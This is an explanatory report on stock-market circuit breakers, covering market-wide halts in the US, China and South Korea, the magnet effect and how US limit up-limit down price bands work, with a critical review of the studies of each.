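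Its own figures support a weaker claim. The group concluded that price movements after the halts were at about their January level. But in its detailed discussion, only the movements of exchange-traded funds returned to roughly that level, while movements in general settled at the level of the turbulent weeks. The group also found that the opening and reopening auctions together attracted about as many shares as a normal opening in January, and inferred that buyers and sellers had not disappeared. But far more people wanted to trade in March than in January, so the same number of shares could still have been too few.

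*Circuit breakers and market quality*, a study by the World Federation of Exchanges, the trade body for exchanges, compared conditions before and after the halts for stocks just inside and just outside the S&P 500. On average, returns stabilised after trading resumed, selling pressure eased and prices became more informative. The two groups responded alike, which suggests that index membership made no difference. Comparing them cannot show what effect the halts had, because both groups stopped trading. The study also found that firms were more reluctant to offer liquidity after a market-wide halt than after a pause in one stock.

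*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* gives a less favourable picture of the first minutes, using a method called difference-in-differences. The method takes the change where a measure applied and subtracts the change over a similar period where it did not. For example, if the gap between buying and selling prices widens by 6 cents around a halt and by 4 cents in the comparison group, the estimated effect of the halt is 2 cents.

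By this measure, the halts made prices more volatile and widened that gap just after reopening. They also increased trading, especially purchases of the stocks that had fallen most. The study concludes that halts help stabilise the market overall, even though they make conditions worse at first.

Greenwald and Stein's argument predicts the rise in purchases. The wider gap is harder to reconcile with it, because better-informed traders should be willing to trade at closer prices. Both could have happened if long-term investors used the pause to find bargains while market makers stayed wary until they saw the first trades.

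The studies seem to disagree about volatility partly because they use different baselines. Trading after a reopening can easily look calmer than the minutes before the halt, because those minutes were among the worst of the year. Some of the improvement might have happened without the halt, as might some of the recovery after the five-second pause of 2010. Difference-in-differences tries to remove that natural recovery, and by that method the first minutes after reopening look worse.

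The stricter test also needs a comparison, but every US exchange stopped at once, so no comparable market kept trading. Researchers can use other days, but the market usually fell less on those days. Foreign markets are hard to compare because they had different rules and were reacting to different news. The closest case is March 11, when the S&P 500 fell as much as 6.07 percent without triggering a halt. That day shows that a steep fall could end without a halt, but we can't tell from one day how often that would happen.

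The effect of the halts is also hard to separate from that of government action. The Federal Reserve cut interest rates to nearly zero on March 15 and announced a lending facility on March 17, and either could have affected prices more than a 15-minute halt. The evidence supports the claim that the halts were orderly and did no obvious lasting damage. The evidence that they calmed the market is weaker, and none of the studies can establish how far prices would have fallen without them.

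### The halts in South Korea in 2026

South Korea's main index, the KOSPI, had triggered six market-wide halts in 2026 by July 7, as many as in all earlier years combined, according to India Infoline's *Kospi Plunges Over 8%, Triggers Circuit Breaker* (2026). After the halt on November 6, The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026) put the year's total at ten, while Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korean market hit by 'Black Friday' as Kospi plunges below 5,000* (2026) put it at eleven.

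The Korean rule stops trading for 20 minutes when the index has been down at least 8 percent for one minute. It has further thresholds at 15 and 20 percent. Traders can cancel orders during the halt but cannot enter new ones, and a ten-minute auction follows before normal trading resumes, according to UA.News' *South Korea halts trading after KOSPI falls more than 8%* (2026). Most US exchanges accept new orders during a halt. If Greenwald and Stein's argument is right, the auction in Seoul should therefore do more to bring buyers back than the 20-minute halt before it.

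Results have varied. On July 28 the index closed 10.84 percent down, well below the level that had triggered the halt. On October 15 it closed 7.57 percent down. On November 6, according to International Business Times Australia's *KOSPI Plunges 6% After Triggering Circuit Breaker*, it fell as much as 8.7 percent and closed 6.02 percent down after the government held an emergency meeting. Three closing prices cannot establish an effect, but with this many halts researchers could compare days that had a halt with days that nearly triggered one, which the few US halts do not allow.

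The results might not carry over to other markets, because two memory-chip makers, Samsung Electronics and SK hynix, make up more than half of the KOSPI. Just after the halt began on November 6, they were down about 10 and 12 percent, which alone took at least five percentage points off the index. A market-wide halt can therefore depend largely on two stocks. The US working group preferred the S&P 500 to the 30-stock Dow partly because the S&P 500 covers more of the market.

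South Korea also has a milder measure, the sidecar, which resembles throttling more closely than a full halt does. When futures on the country's 200-stock index fall 5 percent for a minute, the exchange suspends selling by computer programs for five minutes while other trading continues. Sidecars can also restrain buying programs. *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high* (Lee, 2026) reports that the exchange had used them 43 times on the KOSPI by July 30, compared with 26 times in all of 2008. The exchange used one again on December 4 after the index fell more than 4 percent, according to The Korea Times' *Bourse operator activates sell-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026).

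Industry officials told Lee that stocks had often kept falling after a sidecar until the full halt triggered. The KOSPI had recorded only eight full halts by then, so most of the 43 sidecars cannot have been followed by one. This is weak evidence that sidecars work, because many 5 percent falls stop before reaching 8 percent without intervention.

The Korea JoongAng Daily editorial *Policy failure is behind roller coaster market* argues that sidecars may even increase volatility, because held-up orders flood the market after five minutes. It adds that the United States dropped a similar measure in 1999 after finding that it did little to slow falls. This flood is a real risk if the programs still have the same number of shares to sell and few new buyers have arrived. On November 6 the sidecar triggered at 9:34 a.m., about a minute after normal trading should have resumed following the full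 halt, so half an hour of halt and auction had not ended the selling in futures.

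## Does the prospect of a halt make traders sell sooner?

Traders who expect a halt have a reason to sell before it begins, and their sales push the price towards the level that triggers it. Economists call this the magnet effect. If the effect is strong, a rule meant to interrupt a wave of selling causes some of that selling. China dropped its market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016 after four trading days in which the magnet effect seemed to occur, but evidence from other markets is mixed.

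### Two traders and one threshold

Subrahmanyam (1994), in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*, argued that a halt rule leads people to trade earlier than they would like, which can make price movements larger. Selling early has a cost because the seller has to accept the bids already in the order book instead of spreading the sale over several hours as new buyers arrive.

Suppose a stock is at $96.50, and the exchange will close the market for the day if it falls to $95. The order book holds offers to buy 1,000 shares in each one-dollar price range. Ann has 1,000 shares to sell and Ben has 500. Both need the cash today and will owe a $5 late-payment penalty for each share they don't sell. If they sell gradually, new buyers replace those whose offers have been filled, and Ann and Ben get about $96.50 a share.

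Ann could instead sell everything at once. That would push the price down to $95.50 and get her an average of $96 a share, 50 cents less than if she sold gradually. Getting stuck would cost her $5 a share, so selling at once is the better choice if she thinks the chance of a closure is above 10 percent. She thinks it is 15 percent, so she sells.

Ben had thought a closure very unlikely and planned to wait. Now the price is only 50 cents above the threshold, and he puts the chance of a closure at 40 percent. Selling at once will bring him an average of $95.25, which is $1.25 less than he could get by waiting if the market stays open. Selling is therefore the better choice if the chance of a closure is above 25 percent. He sells, the price falls to $95 and the market closes. Nothing about the company has changed, and without the rule the price would have stayed near $96.50.

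Ann's estimate depends partly on what she expects Ben to do. If each were sure the other would wait, neither would need to hurry. *Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) compares downward spirals in stock prices with bank runs, in which people withdraw their money because they expect others to, and treats both as failures of coordination.

Some traders may react in the opposite way. Subrahmanyam argued in 1997, and again in *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, a later review for the UK government, that a trader with private information may place smaller orders for fear that one large sale will trigger the halt. More of the small orders then come from informed sellers, so market makers protect themselves by offering worse prices on all small orders, which hurts small investors.

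The review also describes a 2001 laboratory experiment in which participants traded faster as the price approached the trigger for a halt. Unlike in a real market, an experimenter can run the same market with and without a halt rule, but a laboratory market has lower stakes and a less varied group of traders.

### A model in which nobody panics

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) derives the magnet effect without assuming late-payment penalties or frightened sellers. Its model has two groups of investors who see the same facts but disagree about how fast a stock's value will grow. The optimists borrow from the pessimists to hold more stock than their own money would buy. In the model, the market closes for the rest of the day if the price falls 5 percent.

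Borrowing to buy stock is much safer while the market is open. Suppose an optimist has $100, borrows $300 and buys $400 of stock. A 25 percent fall would wipe him out, but as long as he can trade, he can sell some stock after each small loss and repay part of the loan. Once the market closes, he cannot sell anything, however bad the news. Investors in the model never accept any chance of losing everything, so the optimists repay all their loans by the time the market closes. To repay them, they must sell stock to the pessimists, who will buy it only at a price they consider low enough.

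Suppose the optimists value the stock at $100 and the pessimists at $98.50. In normal trading, the model's price is an average of the two, weighted by each group's wealth, so it is about $99.85 if the optimists have 90 percent of the wealth. At the threshold it is $98.50, because only the pessimists' opinion counts. The threat of closure has lowered the price by $1.35 without any news. If the optimists had only half the wealth, the price would start at $99.24 and fall by 74 cents. The rule therefore lowers the price more when pessimists hold less of the wealth, a result that Chen and colleagues call surprising.

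The optimists anticipate this and start selling before the price reaches the threshold, so the price falls faster than the stock's underlying value. In the main calculation, the underlying value has a daily volatility (the standard deviation of its change over a day) of 3 percent. If the price reaches the threshold a quarter of the way through the day, the price's volatility at that point is 6 percent, compared with a peak of about 3.2 percent without the rule. If it reaches the threshold three-quarters of the way through, the volatility is 4.5 percent, because the halt is then shorter. The rule has a smaller effect on the price itself, at most 1.2 percent at the earlier time and 0.3 percent at the later one.

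The rule makes gaps of more than 6.5 percent between the day's high and low less likely, but gaps of 4.5 to 6.5 percent more likely. A regulator who sets a threshold by counting how often prices fell that far in the past will therefore underestimate how often the new rule will halt trading.

The result depends heavily on the investors' refusal to risk ruin. Chen and colleagues tried a version in which the stock can lose only a limited amount while the market is closed, so optimists can safely keep some of their loans. The results were much the same when optimists had 30 or 60 percent of the wealth. But when they had 90 percent, the share used in the main calculation, the results reversed, and the rule raised prices and reduced volatility.

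The model's market also stays closed for the rest of the day, whereas a 15-minute halt exposes a borrower to much less bad news. Everyone in the model already has the same information, so it can measure a harm from halts but not their main benefit, which Greenwald and Stein thought was informing buyers. According to a later abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Are “circuit breakers” overrated?* (2023), a circuit breaker tends to leave investors worse off overall when people trade mainly to share risk, and better off when they trade mainly on irrational bets.

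Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) report in the published version of the paper that market data support the model. They used E-mini futures trades from 2013 to 2020, according to Vereckey, and measured how far the market was from the nearest threshold. As that distance shrank, volatility and trading volume rose, and sharp falls became more likely. Volatility rose fastest close to the threshold.

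This matches the prediction, but large falls usually bring more volatility and heavier trading whether or not a halt is near. The last 35 minutes of the US trading day offer a way to separate the two explanations, because a 7 percent fall doesn't stop trading then. If volatility rose just as steeply in those minutes as the market neared a 7 percent fall, the halt rule would probably not be the cause.

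### China's four days in January 2016

China's rule took effect on January 1, 2016, after a turbulent year for its stock market. The rule was based on the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen. A 5 percent move in the index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 percent move closed the market for the day. China Daily (2016) noted that rises counted as well as falls.

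Monday, January 4, was the first trading day under the rule. Trading stopped after the index fell 5 percent, and within seven minutes of the reopening the index was down 7 percent. Bloomberg's *China's seven-minute selling frenzy that shook global markets* (2016) reported that volume in those seven minutes rose to its highest of the day, and described investors scrambling to sell before another halt locked them in.

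On Thursday the index fell 5 percent in the first 13 minutes (Stewart, 2016, *China ‘circuit breaker’ halts share trading*). This time the fall reached 7 percent one minute after trading reopened, according to DW. Investors could trade for only about 14 minutes that day. In the evening the China Securities Regulatory Commission suspended the rule. Its spokesman said that the rule "was not the main reason for the market slump" but that it had done more harm than good (Fortune, 2016, *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout*).

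The narrow gap between the two thresholds made waiting risky. When trading resumed after the first halt, anyone who needed to sell that day knew that a further fall of two percentage points would prevent them from doing so. SHINE's *Circuit breaker may have exacerbated markets plunge* quotes a warning that thresholds so close together would cause a "selling stampede" before the second was reached. Chinese rules also discouraged buyers by preventing them from reselling shares on the day they bought them, which excluded traders who would normally buy in a plunge and sell minutes later.

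When the gap between the first threshold and the closing threshold is narrow, the rule also closes markets that would have recovered. If the US rule had closed the market after a 9 percent fall, two points beyond the first threshold, trading would have ended early on three of the four halt days of March 2020, even if nobody had traded differently. One was March 18, when the S&P 500 regained almost half of its loss by the close.

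The news was also bad in China that week. Stewart reported that a six-month ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire, which gave other investors a reason to sell first. This fear could account for the initial 5 percent falls, but it explains the rush after each reopening less well, because investors had known about the ban before the market opened. However, orders also build up during a halt, and a backlog of sell orders could cause heavy volume and a quick fall even if nobody feared the second threshold.

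Studies of those days disagree. *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets* (Sifat and Mohamad, 2020) cites one by Wong and colleagues that found a magnet effect in the indexes and in individual stocks, and one by Hao that found none. Wang, Xu and Zhang used order book records and found that selling increasingly outweighed buying in individual stocks as the threshold approached.

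*The Magnet Effect of Circuit Breakers* (Jian, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) examines index futures. When a halt was near, neither the chance of a price fall nor volatility changed much, but Sifat and Mohamad note that sudden downward jumps became more likely. This is roughly what a run would look like because, as with Ann and Ben, little happens until one person hurries, and then others follow at once. A test for a steady drift towards the threshold could miss a run.

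None of these studies can show how much of the selling the rule caused, because it was triggered only four times, on two days, and there was no Chinese stock market without the rule for comparison. The rule probably did speed up the final two percentage points of each fall, when the incentive to hurry was strongest and prices moved fastest. The case that it caused the first five percentage points is weak.

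### March 2020 and the wider evidence

The US halts of March 2020 seem to contradict the theory of a magnet effect, in which the prospect of a halt makes traders sell sooner. The World Federation of Exchanges study of those halts found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before them. Aggressive trading means accepting offers already in the order book instead of posting one's own and waiting. If the magnet effect had been strong, aggressive trading should have increased.

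The federation has an interest in showing that its members' safeguards work, but the finding is plausible. The first halt of the day lasted only 15 minutes and the next threshold was far away, so being caught in that halt would have done most sellers little harm. The evidence is still limited, because three of the four halts came so soon after the opening that traders had little time to react to the threshold.

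The stocks in the study, near the cutoff for the S&P 500, were also smaller than most in the index. Someone who wanted to get out of the market before a halt would more likely have sold E-mini futures, where Chen and colleagues found volume rising. Both findings could therefore be correct.

Less aggressive selling doesn't always steady the price, because buyers may be leaving too. Sifat and Mohamad describe a study of the New York Stock Exchange on October 27, 1997, which found that traders cancelled an unusual number of standing buy orders in the nine minutes before the market neared its threshold.

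In their survey, Sifat and Mohamad list 33 tests of the magnet effect, 21 of which found it, and conclude that researchers are far from a consensus. Many of the tests cover the same few Asian markets, and most concern limits on single stocks, not halts of the whole market, so the positive and negative results can't simply be tallied against each other. Evidence for the effect is weaker in futures, perhaps because a trader who cannot sell one contract can often sell a close substitute. Some studies found a repellent effect, with prices turning back as they approached the limit.

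Limits on single stocks can also attract prices for a reason other than traders' fear of being locked in. VoxChina's *Daily Price Limits and the Magnet Effect* describes speculators who push a Chinese stock up to its daily limit and sell it at a profit the next day. Earlier studies had found a weaker pull towards the lower limit than towards the upper one. In Chen and colleagues' model, by contrast, only a threshold below the current price attracts it, and one above makes it less likely to rise that far. Tests that found a pull towards upper limits therefore give little support to the lock-in explanation.

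These tests lack a good comparison, as do the studies of whether halts calm the market. A price that is already down 4 percent may well end up down 5 percent, whether or not a 5 percent drop triggers a halt.

### What would weaken the effect

The effect of a threshold depends on how far away it is relative to the market's normal moves. If an index has a daily standard deviation of 1 percent, a 5 percent fall is five standard deviations and very rare. If the standard deviation is 2.5 percent, the same fall is only two standard deviations, and traders will often have to think about the halt. Chen told Vereckey that China should therefore have set a wider band than the United States, but it chose a narrower one. A threshold can also be too wide, as the 10 percent threshold was in the flash crash of May 2010, when it failed to stop the fall.

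Shorter halts should also help, because they reduce what a trader loses by getting stuck. In the example, Ann hurried because a closure would have cost her $5 a share. If trading were certain to resume in 15 minutes, she could still make her payment and avoid the penalty, so she would have no reason to give up 50 cents a share to sell early. China's first halt also lasted 15 minutes, but after it sellers had to worry about a closure until the next morning. A short first halt therefore loses much of its benefit if a long one can follow within minutes.

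Ann's choice also depends on the price she expects at the reopening. She gains by waiting for the auction if she thinks the halt will bring in buyers, but she should sell beforehand if she thinks it will only delay further falls. Beliefs about halts can therefore be partly self-fulfilling, and the events of January 4 would have given Chinese investors good reason to sell quickly on January 7.

Keeping the trigger secret would stop traders from rushing to sell before a known price is reached. According to Sifat and Mohamad, Subrahmanyam argued in the 1990s for giving officials discretion over when to halt trading and for adding some randomness. If trading might halt anywhere between $90 and $95, no single price is the last chance to sell. But traders then worry throughout that range, and buyers face more uncertainty. In May 2010, market makers withdrew partly because they did not know which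 trades would stand. Secrecy could therefore weaken the magnet effect among sellers but drive away the buyers a falling market needs.

Another option is to trigger the halt by something other than price. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, a theoretical paper, finds, like Chen and colleagues, that a halt at a fixed price pulls the price towards it. In its model, a halt triggered by a set level of volatility does this less. Chen also favours looking for direct signs of disorder. He told Vereckey that he saw no obvious signs of it as the market neared the threshold in March 2020, so trading could probably have continued safely.

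Such triggers reduce the problem but don't remove it. Sifat and Mohamad discuss an indicator, which some researchers have proposed as an early warning, that uses trading volume to estimate how many traders have private information. If it also triggered halts, traders who saw it rising would rush to sell, and their lopsided selling would raise it further. The same could happen with any public measure that responds to the trading it is supposed to restrain.

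## How do limit up-limit down bands slow one stock while the others keep trading?

When a US stock's price gets stuck at the edge of its band, limit up-limit down pauses trading in that stock on every venue at once, while other stocks keep trading. This happened 10,763 times in 2025, or about 43 times a trading day among roughly 10,800 stocks and funds, according to the *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) from the LULD Plan Operating Committee, which represents the exchanges that run the scheme. Most pauses involve small companies, but on August 24, 2015, simultaneous pauses in many securities made it harder to trade others linked to them.

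### The rule, step by step

Take a stock in the S&P 500 that trades at about $100 in the middle of the day.

1. A central data processor averages the prices of the stock's trades over the previous five minutes. The result, $100, is the reference price.
2. The processor sets a band 5 percent either side of it, from $95 to $105. No venue may carry out a trade outside the band.
3. The reference price follows the average in steps. It changes only when it has applied for at least 30 seconds and the new average is at least 1 percent away. If the average slips to $99.40, the band stays where it is. At $99, the band moves to between $94.05 and $103.95.
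4. Suppose that sellers rush in while the reference price is still $100, and the lowest price at which anyone offers to sell drops to $95. This starts a "limit state" of up to 15 seconds, in which the stock can trade only at $95 and the reference price stays fixed. If buyers take all the shares on offer at $95, or the sellers withdraw them, normal trading resumes.
5. If some of those shares are still on offer after 15 seconds, the exchange that lists the stock declares a five-minute pause, which applies to all venues.
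6. The listing exchange reopens the stock with an auction, and the auction price becomes the new reference price. If that price is $93, the new band runs from $88.35 to $97.65.

The rule works the same way for rises, and a bid at $105 starts the 15-second period. The width of the band depends on the stock's previous closing price and on which of two groups it belongs to.

| Previous closing price | S&P 500 and Russell 1000 stocks, and widely traded funds | All other stocks and funds |
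|---|---|---|
| Above $3 | 5 percent | 10 percent |
| $0.75 to $3 | 20 percent | 20 percent |
| Below $0.75 | 15 cents or 75 percent, whichever is less | 15 cents or 75 percent, whichever is less |

These widths double in the last 25 minutes of the trading day, except for stocks priced above $3 in the right-hand column. At 3:40 p.m., the $100 stock could trade from $90 to $110.

The 15 seconds are meant to distinguish a brief shortage of buyers from a lasting change in price. In 2025, only 11 percent of the 97,195 limit states led to pauses. *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan and Associated Events*, an earlier study by SEC economists Moise and Flaherty (2017), found that more than 90 percent of limit states ended within five seconds. Trading firms' computers can send new orders in that time, but a person can hardly read the screen, so people get their chance to respond during the five-minute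 pause.

A stock can become hard to sell even when it is in neither a limit state nor a pause. Suppose the band is still $95 to $105, the best bid is $94 and the lowest offer is $98. Nobody can sell at $94 because that price is outside the band, but the offer at $98 is inside it, so the 15 seconds do not start. Exchanges call this a straddle state, and it occurred more than a million times in 2025. Most last a few seconds, but in less than four months of 2014, Moise and Flaherty counted over 4,000 in smaller securities that lasted more than half an hour. The listing exchange may declare a pause in such cases, but none did so in the period they studied. The operating committee regards straddle states as much less important than pauses, because they usually reflect a wide gap between bids and offers in a stock that hardly anyone is trading.

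### What a moving reference price misses

Because the band follows the price, a stock can fall a long way without reaching the edge. Suppose the $100 stock starts falling 1 percent a minute, with trades spread evenly over time. After five minutes, the average covers prices from the whole fall, the earliest of them about 5 percent above the current price. The average is therefore about 2.5 percent above the current price, and it stays that far above as long as the stock keeps falling at the same pace.

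| Minutes since the fall began | Price | Average over the last five minutes | Lower edge of a 5 percent band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $95.10 | $97.53 | $92.65 |
| 10 | $90.44 | $92.75 | $88.11 |
| 20 | $81.79 | $83.88 | $79.69 |
| 30 | $73.97 | $75.86 | $72.07 |

After half an hour the stock has lost 26 percent without touching the band. The reference price moves in steps of at least 1 percent, so the true lower edge can be up to 1 percent higher than the table shows. Even then, the price doesn't reach the edge, because it is at most about 3.5 percent below the reference price. By the same arithmetic, a steady fall reaches the edge of a 5 percent band only if it exceeds about 1.6 percent a minute.

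A band fixed at 10 percent below the previous day's close of $100 would have stopped this fall after ten and a half minutes. Many European exchanges use both kinds of limit, checking each price against the last trade and also against the last auction. The fixed limit catches slow falls, but it also interferes with trading when a company has published bad news that makes its shares worth 15 percent less.

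Whether the gap is a fault depends on the purpose of the pause. If the pause is meant to give people time to notice a fall and look for a cause, they already have that time when a stock takes half an hour to lose a quarter of its value. The moving band is much less suitable for limiting losses. It would also fail to stop a cascade of forced selling that proceeded slowly enough.

### Fewer pauses for large stocks and more for small ones

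Limit up-limit down replaced the simpler single-stock circuit breakers that US exchanges introduced in June 2010, a month after the flash crash. Those breakers paused trading in a stock for at least five minutes if its price moved 10 percent within five minutes. Because a trade triggered the pause, someone had to buy or sell at the extreme price before it began, and a single mistaken order could halt trading in a healthy stock. Limit up-limit down responds to bids and offers instead, so it can prevent trades at extreme prices before they happen.

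The new rule should therefore have reduced pauses and cancelled trades. Moise and Flaherty tested this by comparing the last four months under the old breakers with the summer of 2013, when only large stocks and widely traded funds had bands, and the summer of 2014, when every stock did.

| Average pauses a day | Old breakers, December 2012 to April 2013 | Summer 2013 | Summer 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
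| Large stocks and widely traded funds | 0.44 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| All others | 0.49 | No bands yet | 29.19 |

The drop for large stocks is statistically significant but rests on small numbers, as 0.21 a day is only about 16 pauses in the whole summer. The jump for smaller stocks is too large to be chance. It came partly because the old breakers did not operate in the first 15 minutes of the day, which produced 24 percent of the smaller stocks' pauses in 2014. Another 36 percent came in the next five minutes, because the bands at the time were twice as wide until 9:45 a.m., and when they narrowed, many quotes that had been inside them were left outside. Without those 20 minutes, smaller stocks still had more than 11 pauses a day, over 20 times the old figure.

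Moise and Flaherty suggest that faulty reference prices and narrower limits account for much of the increase. When a stock had no opening trade, its first reference price was halfway between the best bid and the best offer, which could be far from any reasonable price. For example, a stock that closed at $20 might open with one bid at $15 and one offer at $45. The midpoint is $30, and a 20 percent band around it has a lower limit of $24, so the stock could not trade at its previous closing price.

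In April 2016 the SEC approved a change that uses the previous close in such cases. The exchanges reported far fewer pauses afterwards, and the SEC's economists confirmed this, according to the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment* (2019). But the operating committee's totals for 2025 imply about 0.005 pauses a day per smaller security, compared with an average of 0.004 in 2014. Markets differed in many ways between those years, so this doesn't show that the change failed. It does suggest that faulty opening prices only partly explained the pauses, and that a stock with few bids and offers can easily reach a 10 percent band.

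After 87 percent of pauses in large stocks in 2014, the price took no more than a minute from reopening to return to within 5 percent of its earlier level. Moise and Flaherty conclude that most of these pauses followed a temporary shortage of buyers or sellers that the 15-second limit state had not resolved. The pause may have brought the missing traders back, or they may have been about to return anyway.

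The bands did not reduce the number of cancelled trades compared with the old breakers. The number was lower in 2013, but it also fell for smaller stocks, which had no bands yet, so the bands can't have been the reason. In 2014 it was higher. One reason the bands didn't reduce cancellations is that the exchanges' rules on cancelling mistaken trades did not match them. For large stocks above $50, an exchange could cancel a trade even if it was less than 5 percent from the market price and so within the band. A market maker who bought at $96.50 in a falling market still could not be sure of keeping the shares, just as in May 2010.

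The exchanges used a different measure in their own assessment and got a more favourable result. They counted days when a single stock had six or more cancelled trades, and found fewer under the bands. Both findings could be right, because a band stops a runaway price before it produces dozens of absurd trades but does nothing about an isolated mistake a few percent from the market. The SEC gave more weight to the exchanges' result when it made the scheme permanent in 2019, pointing out that Moise and Flaherty's data predated the repair to opening prices. It also cited another study by its staff, in which the bands reduced brief, extreme price swings more than the old breakers had, although the exchanges acknowledged that this finding depended on the method.

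### August 24, 2015

When US stock markets opened on Monday, August 24, 2015, the largest fund that tracks the S&P 500 was already down more than 5 percent from Friday's close. The E-mini future had fallen by its 5 percent limit, and trading in it stopped from 9:25 to 9:30. The main official account is the SEC staff research note *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015). Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility* reprints its summary.

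The fund opened 5.2 percent down at 9:30, was 7.8 percent down by 9:35 and had recovered past its opening price by 9:40. The worst of the fall and the first rebound took about ten minutes, as long as two pauses. In the opening minutes, the offers in the order book were smaller than normal by more than 70 percent for the largest companies and more than 90 percent for exchange-traded funds. Trading volume was several times higher than normal.

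White, then chair of the SEC, said that the fall triggered pauses in a number of securities, many of them exchange-traded funds and similar products, according to Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs*. She added that some of these had apparently traded far below the value of their holdings.

The bands did much less to slow the falls in some of the biggest companies' stocks. Six of the 41 largest fell more than 20 percent below Friday's close soon after they opened, but only one of the six had a pause. The bands then in force allowed such falls without a pause. If a stock closed at $100 on Friday and opened at $90 on Monday, its first reference price was $90. The band was twice its normal width at that hour, so the stock could drop to $81 before reaching the lower edge. If the average price of its trades then slipped to $87, the lower edge moved down to $78.30.

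The market-wide halt did not trigger either, because the official index was based on outdated prices. It showed a fall of 5.2 percent, while the stocks in it were down 8 percent at current prices. The same problem later delayed the halt of March 9, 2020.

### How pauses separate a fund from its holdings

Trading firms keep a fund's price close to the value of its holdings, as they do with index futures. Suppose a fund holds $95 of stocks per share but trades at $94.90. A firm buys the fund's shares, sells the stocks for $95 and earns ten cents per share. It can later exchange the fund shares for the stocks it has sold. Its purchases push the fund's price up until the gap closes.

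A pause in the holdings makes this trade risky. If the stocks that make up a tenth of the fund stop trading, the firm can sell only $85.50 worth and still carries the risk on the other $9.50. If those stocks reopen 20 percent lower, it loses $1.90, or 19 times the profit it sought. The firm will therefore buy the fund only at a price well below $95. If it has no reliable price for half of the holdings, it may not bid at all. When the fund itself pauses, the gap remains because nobody can buy the cheap fund shares until it reopens.

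Other obstacles on August 24 had the same effect. By 9:35 the New York Stock Exchange had opened trading in only 38 percent of the S&P 500 companies it lists, although their shares were trading on other venues. A separate rule allowed short sales, which are sales of borrowed shares, only above the best bid in more than 2,000 securities. A firm that wanted to short a fund's holdings therefore had to wait for a buyer to meet its price. Each obstacle applied to one security at a time, but the trade that links a fund to its holdings needs all those securities to be open at once.

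The bands also held prices down during the recovery. Suppose a fund has fallen to $80 while its holdings are worth $100, and buyers are ready to bid it back up. With a 5 percent band, trading stops at $84. If the auction reopens the fund at that same price, trading stops again at $88.20, $92.61 and $97.24 before the fund can reach $100. The four pauses take at least 21 minutes, and anyone who sells during that time gets too little. The bands narrowed at 9:45, just as prices were recovering. Buyers who could bid up to $88 for the $80 fund at 9:44 could bid no more than $84 a minute later, and a bid at that limit started the 15-second wait. Several large trading firms and fund managers later told the SEC that the narrowing had made it harder for traders to find correct prices that morning.

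The fund would have needed only one pause if the auction could have reopened it at $100. The exchanges had different auction procedures, so whether this was possible depended on where the fund was listed. The law firm Katten highlighted this lack of a uniform approach in its summary of the staff note.

The rules could also lead to repeated pauses when no auction took place. If the listing exchange had not reopened a security after ten minutes, other venues could resume trading in it without an auction, and the reference price returned to its pre-pause level. For example, a stock might pause at $95 with a reference price of $100 when buyers thought it was worth $85. When trading resumed, the band would again be $95 to $105, nobody would want to buy at $95, and the stock could pause again 15 seconds later.

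### The repairs

The main fixes took effect in November 2017. No venue may now resume trading in a paused stock until the listing exchange has held its auction, which brings all the waiting orders together. The exchanges also made their auctions more alike. Each auction starts with a limited price range, and if buying and selling do not balance within it, the exchange extends the auction and widens the range. The stock worth $85 can therefore reach that price in a single auction, however long that takes. If a technical fault prevents the auction, the next reference price is the band limit at which the stock paused. For the same stock, that is $95, so the price can then fall as far as $90.25, the lower limit of the new band.

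In 2019 the SEC also approved ending the double-width bands at the opening. The wider bands were meant to allow for larger price swings at that time of day, but more than a fifth of all limit states and pauses came in the five minutes after the bands narrowed. The exchanges estimated that using the narrower bands from 9:30 would raise the number of stocks with a limit state in the opening period from 1.3 to 5.5 a day. They expected the real increase to be smaller because traders would learn to keep their quotes inside the new limits. Market makers would also be somewhat more certain that their trades would stand, since fewer trades would be extreme enough for the exchanges to cancel. In 2025 the first 15 minutes, 4 percent of the trading day, still produced 17 percent of all pauses, but the operating committee saw no need to adjust the bands again.

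The latest change extends price bands to overnight trading. US exchanges are preparing to trade almost around the clock on weekdays, and the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) sets bands from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m., planned to start on December 6, 2026. Unlike the daytime bands, they stay fixed all night. The lower band is 20 percent below either the official close or the last sale before 7:45 p.m., whichever is lower, and the upper band is 20 percent above the higher of the two. A stock that closed at $100 and last traded at $97 could trade between $77.60 and $120.

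At night, a stock that reaches the edge of its price band will not enter a pause. The listing exchange may halt it instead, in which case it stays closed for the rest of the night session. The SEC reasons that few people trade at those hours, so it is better to wait for a session with more buyers than to hold an auction at 2 a.m. A five-minute pause is of little use when few people are trading. The exchanges describe the arrangement as temporary and will propose a permanent one once they have data.

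### What studies of single-stock halts have found

Single-stock halts are easier to study than market-wide ones because they are frequent and other stocks keep trading. The largest European study, *Market impacts of circuit breakers* (Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues, 2020), comes from staff at the European Securities and Markets Authority, the EU's markets regulator. It covers 8,896 halts on 20 trading venues between April and December 2016. The sample includes the day after the British vote to leave the EU, when stocks had more than 1,000 halts, compared with an average of 44 a day.

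The study compared the ten minutes before each halt with the ten minutes after. Prices moved less after the halt, but the gap between buying and selling prices was wider, which made trading more expensive. The halts did not make it harder for traders to arrive at a correct price. The results for exchange-traded funds were mixed and based on only 131 halts.

The evidence that trading is calmer after a halt is weaker than the size of the sample suggests. As with the market-wide halts, some of the calm would probably have come anyway. The main comparison also leaves out any halt within ten minutes of another in the same stock. Guillaumie and colleagues explain that prices moved too much around those halts for an orderly comparison. But these are also the cases in which the first halt failed to calm the market, so leaving them out makes halts look more effective than they were. The study also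 leaves out the first and last 15 minutes of the day, and fewer than half of the original halts remain.

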